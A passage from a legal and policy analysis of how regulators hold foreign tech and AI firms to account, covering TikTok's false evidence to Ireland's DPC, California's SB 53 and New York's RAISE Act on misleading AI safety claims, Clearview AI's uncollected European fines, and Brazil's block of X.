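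The DPC had asked the right question and had three and a half years to test the answer, but it still based its decision on TikTok's "assertions and representations". Irish officials can inspect an office in Dublin but not a data centre in China. Tracing what an app sends from a phone, as South Korea did with DeepSeek, would not have shown where TikTok stored the data afterwards.

### What the €530 million was for

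The larger fine, €485 million, was for transferring data without ensuring that it was properly protected in China. The smaller fine, €45 million, was for TikTok's 2021 privacy policy, which did not name China or explain that staff there could open the data. This smaller fine comes close to a penalty for misrepresentation, since the policy was a materially incomplete statement to the public. The DPC expressed "deep concern" about TikTok's false statement to the regulator but imposed no penalty for it.

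The false answer also narrowed the case. The DPC wrote that it had been unable to investigate all of TikTok's transfers to China, so the decision left some of them out. The DPC could have started again with a new draft, but it was probably right not to, since TikTok would have gained months of delay from its own mistake.

Instead the DPC opened a second inquiry in July 2025, into the storage in China. According to the DPC's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025), the inquiry also covers Article 31 of the GDPR, the duty to cooperate with a regulator. Article 31 is the DPC's most direct way to punish the false evidence, but it's not a very good one, because an honest mistake may not breach a duty to cooperate and the maximum fine is only 2 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with 4 percent for an unlawful transfer. The DPC does not appear to have reached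 a decision in the second inquiry yet.

### The appeal

TikTok appealed on 27 May 2025. Under Irish law, the appeal automatically suspended the fines but not the DPC's order to stop the transfers, so TikTok asked the High Court to suspend the order too. In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*, the judge, Mulcahy (2025), records the company's claim that obeying would cost it billions of euros, most of which it could never recover. The DPC replied that the rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk. The High Court suspended the order in November 2025. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

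On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld both findings that TikTok had broken the law, but cancelled the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the DPC was wrong to refuse to consider TikTok's third expert report on Chinese law and had failed to explain why the company's newer safeguards made no difference. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reported that the fine still stood, but the judge dealt with the fines separately, in a judgment of 30 June. Whatever the final sum, it can't include a penalty for the false evidence, because the DPC never treated that as an infringement in this case.

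Part of the June judgment should help other regulators with little access. TikTok argued that the DPC should have examined Chinese law for itself. The court held that the DPC only had to find a gap in the company's own assessment, because the company must demonstrate that the data is safe. The DPC therefore won its case without proving that anyone in China had misused the data.

An AI law could likewise require developers to show that they had tested a model properly, and could penalise gaps in the evidence. The regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. This would work against a developer with incomplete records, but not against one whose records are complete and wrong. TikTok gave a clear answer about storage, and years of questions did not expose the error in it.

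### California's ban on misleading safety claims

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is aimed specifically at false claims about AI safety. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state.

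Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks.

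There is an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions, so one that sincerely repeats a figure it should have checked could still be liable. Showing that a statement was unreasonable is much easier than proving a deliberate lie, because the Attorney General can compare what the company said with what its files showed at the time.

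The penalties are less strict. Only California's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that in about 26 minutes. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a claim repeated in several documents might attract several penalties. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section covers only large ones. Before passing the bill, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

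The definition of catastrophic risk also narrows the ban. It covers only foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim about privacy or the quality of medical advice would usually fall outside the ban, unless it also misdescribed how the company follows its framework.

The Attorney General does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could make it only because OpenAI had published the framework, but outsiders could not see the internal records that might have settled the dispute.

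### New York's version, and the threat from Washington

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has largely followed it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no cases under it yet. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

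The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned only statements that a developer knew to be false or materially misleading. Such a rule needs no good-faith exception because it doesn't cover honest mistakes, but violations are much harder to prove. In 2026 the state rewrote the Act to resemble California's law. A developer that meets California's test of good faith and reasonableness will probably be safe in New York too.

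Federal law could displace both Acts. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force must convince a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal one. Congress could pre-empt state AI laws directly, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them.

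### What a foreign regulator gets from these laws

A regulator in Nairobi can read the same frameworks and model reports as one in Sacramento for free. It can compare a developer's public promises with what the developer tells it in private. If the two differ, the regulator has a good reason to ask more questions.

California's ban might cover even a false claim about catastrophic risk in a letter to the Kenyan regulator. Legislators did not limit the ban to statements made to Americans or published in the state, so the letter seems to fall within its wording. Kenya can't sue, but it can send the letter to California's Attorney General. That office has a limited budget and cases nearer home, so it may not pursue the complaint.

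Most of the more revealing information never reaches foreign governments. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The Act lets officials share those reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign regulators. California will publish only anonymised, combined figures, starting in 2027.

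Whistleblower protections raise a similar problem. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they report to a foreign regulator. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, although an outside tester may be best placed to know that a company has exaggerated its tests.

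California could easily fix some of this by letting its officials share incident reports with trusted foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. The developer would lose little, and those regulators could check whether it had given them the same account it gave California.

### An overstated test

Suppose a Californian developer wants to sell a model to clinics in a country of five million people. It tells the country's health regulator that an outside laboratory spent 300 hours testing the model for dangerous medical advice and help with making biological weapons, and found no serious failures. In fact, the laboratory tested an earlier version for 30 hours and reported four serious failures. The regulator raises no objection, and the health ministry buys the model. A year later, a former contractor tells a journalist what happened.

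The state and others could try several remedies.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What they must prove | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | The ministry | The claim was part of the contract or persuaded the ministry to sign, and it was false; for damages, also the loss | Cancellation and compensation |
| Consumer law | The country's consumer authority | The company made the claim to consumers and it was likely to mislead them; usually not intent | A correction, refunds or a fine |
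| Criminal law on false statements | The country's prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt, that someone knowingly gave an official false information that mattered | A conviction, if the person is within reach |
| American securities law | The US regulator or investors | The company misled investors about something important to them, usually on purpose or recklessly; private investors must also show reliance and loss | Penalties, or damages for investors |
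| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The claim was materially false and concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

Contract law looks like the state's best option, because the ministry would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it and could sue in whatever court the contract names. But the developer made its claim to the regulator, and a standard contract may exclude statements made outside it. The ministry should therefore write the testing claims into the contract before signing, along with rights to see the laboratory's report and to get a refund if the claims are false.

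Consumer law would apply only if the developer had also made the claim to the public, for instance on its website. A criminal case would be the hardest, because the employee who wrote the letter may have copied the figure from a colleague and believed it, and the people who knew it was false are probably in California. American securities law protects investors, and few of them would care what a company told a country of five million people, though they might care a lot if the same false figure appeared in a safety report that hospitals everywhere relied on.

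SB 53 would cover only the half of the false claim about biological weapons, because help with such weapons is one of the catastrophic risks it lists. Dangerous medical advice to individual patients would not normally count as one. Any penalty would go to California, not to the clinics.

### Proving that the statement was false

Every remedy in the table depends on showing that the claim was false. The state could test the model through its API and might find dangerous medical advice, but that would not prove how many hours the laboratory spent, which version it tested or what it reported. The developer could also say it had changed the model since the laboratory's tests. Only the laboratory's report, its contract or someone who was there could prove the claim false, and all of these are abroad.

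Under American law, a federal court may order a person or company in the United States to hand over documents for use in a foreign proceeding. The Supreme Court held in 2004, in a dispute about a European Commission investigation of Intel, that this can include proceedings before a regulator. But a federal court may refuse, and the request has to identify the documents sought. Before the contractor spoke, the regulator had no reason to ask for the laboratory's report.

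Suppose a false claim earns a developer $3 million in profit, and the regulator has a one in twenty chance of discovering it. A $1 million fine then costs the developer $50,000 on average. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to make lying unprofitable. If an inspector could read the test records and had an even chance of spotting the lie, a fine of just over $6 million would be enough. These figures leave out damage to the developer's reputation, which could easily cost it more than the fine, but only if somebody discovers the lie.

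Heavier fines, such as those the EU can impose for misleading answers under the AI Act, can make up for some of the access that regulators lack. But the threat of a heavier fine might have kept TikTok from correcting its answer. Australia's parliamentary committee wants to avoid the same problem with incident reports.

A better rule would be lenient about honest mistakes but punish companies that stay silent after discovering them. A company would have to send the regulator a short warning within, say, three days of learning that it had given false information, and preserve the evidence until the regulator had seen it. Under this rule, TikTok would have had to write to the DPC by 22 February 2025 and could not have deleted the data in March. The regulator would still need access to the company's internal messages to establish when the company found out.

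## Collecting penalties from absent companies: Clearview AI and X in Brazil

TikTok has a company in Dublin with staff and money, so Ireland can expect to collect whatever part of its fines survives the appeals. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company in New York, has nothing in Europe to seize. Five European authorities have fined it since 2022, and as far as public evidence shows, none has received any money. In Brazil, X paid its fines and obeyed the Supreme Court within six weeks of being blocked.

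### Nearly €96 million in fines

Clearview collects photographs of faces from websites and social media, turns each face into a numerical code and lets customers, mainly police forces, search for a match. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images (The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). European regulators found that it had no legal basis for processing the faces of people in their countries.

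| Date of decision | Authority | Sum | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2022 | Italy | €20 million | None reported |
| May 2022 | United Kingdom | £7.5 million | Still in litigation |
| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million | Unpaid |
| 17 October 2022 | France | €20 million | Unpaid |
| 13 April 2023 | France, for ignoring the first decision | €5.2 million | None reported |
| 16 May 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million | None reported |

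EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024) reports that Clearview had not paid the French and Greek fines.

The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting their residents' faces and, in several cases, to delete those it had. France gave the company two months to comply and prove it. Clearview sent no proof, so the French regulator added the €5.2 million, according to *Facial recognition*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of European privacy authorities. The Dutch regulator attached further penalties of up to €5.1 million to its four orders. The regulator concluded that Clearview had knowingly continued despite the earlier sanctions, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

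### Why the fines stop at the Atlantic

Clearview called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. Fortune (2024) reports that Hoan Ton-That, its chief executive at the time, said much the same about France in 2022. The company is probably wrong that European law does not apply to it, but it is right about collection, because a French bailiff can seize a bank account in Paris and Clearview doesn't appear to have one.

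Regulators have helped keep Clearview from gaining customers in Europe. Sweden's privacy authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used Clearview, and the Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations that they could expect fines for using it. These measures work because the customers are local, but without European customers, Clearview has no European revenue for a regulator to seize.

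The authorities would therefore have to collect in the United States, where courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Most states, including New York, have adopted a model law that makes foreign money judgments easier to enforce, but it excludes fines and other penalties. Privacy fines are also harder to enforce because they usually come from an agency, not a court. No treaty between the EU and the United States provides for their enforcement.

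Compensation is easier to collect abroad than a fine. In 1892 the US Supreme Court held that whether a judgment is a penalty depends on whether it punishes a wrong against the state or repairs harm to a private person. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California applied this test to €2 million that a French court had awarded because a publisher kept violating the copyright in photographs of Picasso's works. The American court did not treat the award as a fine, because the money was for the owner of the rights.

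Europeans whose faces are in the database could try the same route by suing Clearview for damages at home and asking a New York court to enforce the judgment. They would have to convince an American judge that the European court had a fair basis for hearing a case against a company with no presence in Europe. Each person's damages might also be small, so a lawsuit would make sense only for a large group.

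Even Americans have struggled to get money from Clearview. People who sued it over their photos agreed to a settlement that would have given them a 23 percent stake in the company, a share valued at an estimated $52 million. That estimate puts the whole company at about $225 million, so the European fines come to roughly half its value. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement, partly because the representative of the nationwide group should have signalled agreement first, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

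Clearview obeys courts that have power over it. After a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it stopped collecting images from the state and blocked searches of residents' data. It told courts in British Columbia that it could not do the same there. In February 2026 the province's Court of Appeal upheld an order to stop collecting images of residents' faces and delete those already collected. Justice Karen Horsman saw no reason why Clearview could not do for British Columbia what it had done for Illinois (Biometric Update, *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*). Her reasoning is persuasive, but an Illinois court can punish the company for disobeying much more easily than a Canadian court can.

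The US government has little reason to help other countries collect penalties from Clearview, a US company, because it is one of Clearview's customers. US Customs and Border Protection is building the company's tool into its intelligence work.

### Four years of argument in Britain

Clearview ignored the EU authorities but appealed in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the fine and the order because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and government agencies, which the tribunal considered outside British data protection law.

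The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025, accepting three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. British data protection law covers a company based abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges found that Clearview's processing did, and that selling to foreign governments did not exempt it. A state's immunity for its sovereign acts does not extend to a contractor selling it a service. *The Data Brief*, from 5 Essex Chambers, pointed out that nearly three and a half years after the fine, nobody had yet decided whether Clearview broke the law.

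The Upper Tribunal sent that question back to the lower tribunal, but in December it allowed Clearview to appeal on jurisdiction. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes three questions before the court:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour
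- if not, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers
- if so, whether it escapes the law because those customers are foreign states

Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case, argues that the appeal fails if the answer to the first question is yes, since Clearview doesn't claim immunity for its own activities. Clearview argues that matching faces is not monitoring. It says that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also says that having to delete the data could end its business.

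That last claim is hard to reconcile with Clearview's dismissal of the Dutch decision. If foreign orders had no force, a British one could hardly end a business in New York. Clearview may want to work in Britain again, or may worry that customers and investors would take a final court judgment more seriously than a regulator's decision.

The case matters to other AI companies because Clearview has no British users. If Clearview wins, a foreign developer that scrapes British people's data and sells only to foreign governments may fall outside British data protection law. If the ICO wins, it will have jurisdiction but still no easy way to collect the £7.5 million fine.

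### Pursuing the people who run the company

The Dutch regulator was considering holding Clearview's managers personally liable if the fines proved uncollectable, and planned to investigate whether it could, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024). Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that directors are already liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so, NL Times reported. More than two years later, the regulator does not appear to have fined a director. Ton-That has since left as chief executive, so the regulator would have to show who knew what, and when.

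A fine on a director in New York has the same weakness as a fine on the company, because an American court would treat it as a foreign penalty. Criminal law gives a state more leverage because a person can be arrested. On 28 October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The complaint relies on section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which punishes some privacy violations with up to one year in prison when they are committed for unlawful gain or to cause harm.

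That is just long enough for a European arrest warrant, which requires a maximum sentence of at least twelve months. It is too short for extradition from the United States, which requires a maximum of more than a year and conduct that is also a crime there. A Clearview executive is therefore safe from extradition while in the United States but would risk arrest on a trip to Vienna, much like the French officer in the *Lotus* case, whom Turkey could try because he came into port. The prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone.

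In August 2024, French police detained Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris, and prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes committed by its users. The next month, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Durov denied wrongdoing and said that Telegram had already been cooperating in some countries, but the timing suggests that the arrest had some effect.

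Personal liability works best against a founder who controls the company and wants to travel. It is much harder to justify against an employee who could not have changed the decision. Prosecutors also need to use it rarely and with good evidence, or executives will avoid the countries whose regulators most need to talk to them.

### X in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court had far more leverage over X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes was leading investigations into online attacks on the country's elections and courts. These had become more urgent after supporters of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed government buildings in January 2023. Moraes ordered X to block accounts of people under investigation. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders censorship, and X refused to carry out some of them.

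On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The service stayed online. Brazilian law requires foreign companies authorised to operate in the country to have a representative there who can receive court papers. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one, but X did not do so.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August | Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, says the court has frozen its Brazilian accounts |
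| 30 August | Moraes orders a nationwide block of X |
| 2 September | A panel of five justices upholds the block |
| 13 September | The court takes 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from X's and Starlink's accounts |
| 18 September | X becomes available to some Brazilians again after changing its network provider |
| 19 September | Moraes sets a new fine of 5 million reais a day for evading the block |
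| 20 September | X names a legal representative |
| 8 October | Moraes allows X to return |

The block required network operators to cut off X, which had roughly 20 million users in Brazil. Starlink at first refused to comply while its money was frozen, then gave in on 3 September. Starlink had about 250,000 customers in Brazil and needed a licence from the telecommunications regulator to serve them.

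About 11 million of the 18.35 million reais came from Starlink and the other 7.3 million from X. Two banks, Itaú and Citibank, transferred the money on the court's instructions, so the court did not need either company's consent. Moraes then demanded another 10 million reais for the two days when X had got around the block, and 300,000 in fines imposed on its representative. X paid, but the payment was delayed by several days because X had first sent the money to the wrong bank.

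The fines came to about 28.6 million reais, or a little over $5 million, which Musk could easily afford. Losing one of its larger markets probably put more pressure on X than the fines did. Within days of the block, the rival network Bluesky gained more than two million users, most of them Brazilian. X returned after 39 days, once it had blocked the accounts and appointed the representative it had refused to name in August.

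Brazil could halt X's service and had the means to punish disobedience, but it had no independent access to X's algorithm or records. The court didn't inspect them and didn't need to, because anyone could see whether a blocked account was still visible.

### What critics said about the court's methods

The result does not settle whether the court acted properly. Moraes supervised the investigations, issued the orders and fined X for disobeying them. Many of the orders were secret, and they blocked whole accounts, so people could no longer post even lawful content. The panel's approval partly answers the objection that one judge held too much power, but it came after the block on X had begun.

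The order also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for people or companies that used a VPN to reach X. Brazil's bar association asked the court to reconsider the fine, and Justice Luiz Fux, who otherwise supported the block, objected to fining people who had no part in the case. Moraes initially told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores too, but withdrew that instruction within hours.

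Freezing Starlink's accounts is the hardest step to defend. Moraes reasoned that X and Starlink were one economic group because Musk controlled both. But SpaceX, which owns Starlink, has other shareholders, had no role in the posts and was not a party to the dispute when the court froze its money. Courts in many countries can make one company pay another's debts if the owner has mixed their finances, but they normally hear the second company before taking its money. The court could have reached the same result after a few days' notice and a hearing, and its decision would have been easier to defend.

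Moraes's supporters reply that X had publicly refused to obey a court while continuing to do business in the country. Other platforms received similar orders and challenged them through appeals. If a state lets the richest companies choose which judgments to follow, its law doesn't really bind them. This is a strong defence of blocking X until it appointed a representative, but a much weaker one of the VPN fines or the seizure of Starlink's money.

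The X case also contributed to a diplomatic dispute with the United States. In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Moraes, and President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. The main grievance was Bolsonaro's prosecution, but Trump also complained about orders against American social media companies. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in December 2025.

### What each company stood to lose

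Brazil collected its penalties because X wanted to return and Musk had another company there whose money a judge could reach. The EU had neither advantage with Clearview. Blocking Clearview's website wouldn't help either, because its customers are American police officers and its software collects photos of Europeans' faces from servers around the world.

Rumble, an American video site, falls between the two. It left Brazil in 2023 over similar orders and came back in February 2025. Moraes blocked it within weeks, partly because it had no legal representative. By then Rumble was already suing him in a Florida court. Rumble had only just re-entered the market, so it lost much less from the block than X had, and the same judge using the same method had less effect.

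A useful guide to whether a state can collect a fine is what the company would lose the next day if it refused to pay, and whether anyone inside the country could take it. The company's nationality and the size of the fine made little difference in these cases. All three companies are American, and France demanded five times as much from Clearview as Brazil collected from X and Starlink.

An AI developer with millions of paying subscribers, corporate customers and a planned data centre in a country is closer to X, while one that publishes open weights and sells nothing there is closer to Clearview. The same company can take different positions in different countries. DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea, a market it wanted, but told Italy that Italian law didn't apply to it.

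### Laws that require someone local

Many governments try to secure a point of leverage in advance by requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative, as the EU's AI Act does for developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, the law also known as the Framework Act, has applied since 22 January 2026. It covers foreign AI companies with no address in Korea that meet any one of three main thresholds:

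- worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea

When the Act took effect, officials expected it to cover companies such as OpenAI and Google. The agent must have an address in Korea. Its tasks include submitting the results of the safety measures required for the most powerful models, and asking the science ministry to confirm whether a product counts as high-impact. If the agent breaks the law in doing so, the company is responsible.

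The maximum fine for not appointing an agent is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Paying the fine could cost a large company less than hiring a law firm as its agent. The requirement will probably still work on companies that want good relations with the ministry, but a company like Clearview would ignore it. The GDPR already required Clearview to have a representative in the EU, and the EDPB reports that the Dutch regulator counted its failure to appoint one as a violation.

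Turkey chose penalties that it could apply without a company's cooperation. Under a 2020 law, a social network with more than a million daily users that refused to appoint a representative faced fines, then a ban on new advertising from Turkish businesses, and finally a cut in its bandwidth of up to 90 percent. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all agreed to appoint one by March 2021, before Turkey reached the last step. An advertising ban would work less well against an AI developer, but a state could forbid local banks to process payments for new subscriptions. That would cost the developer money without cutting off users who already rely on its service.

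Critics call such rules "hostage-taking laws" because they put a person within reach of the police. India's 2021 rules require large platforms to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can be prosecuted if the company fails to remove unlawful content. In September 2021, just as voting began in Russia's parliamentary elections, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Moscow. The threat worked on two of the richest companies in the world, and it harmed Russian voters.

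These laws can cause this problem in democracies too. Moraes threatened X's representative in Brazil with arrest and fined her personally, though she did not decide which accounts X blocked. A company may respond by appointing a junior employee or an outside firm that knows nothing about its operations. An AI developer might also keep its engineers out of the country, which would leave the regulator with less access than before.

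A fairer law would punish representatives only for failing at their own tasks, such as keeping documents or passing on letters, and would direct every other penalty at the company. To enforce those penalties, the state would need to hold some of the company's money instead of putting pressure on its staff. It could require the largest foreign developers to deposit a sum with a local bank before selling to the government or to licensed firms, and let a court release it to pay a fine once appeals had ended. The Rome court did something similar when it suspended Italy's fine against OpenAI on condition that the company provide a guarantee. A deposit requirement would not affect a company that sells nothing in the country, and a small state that asked for too much might lose access to the product. But if a developer left after making the deposit, the state could collect the fine from it without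 going to an American court.
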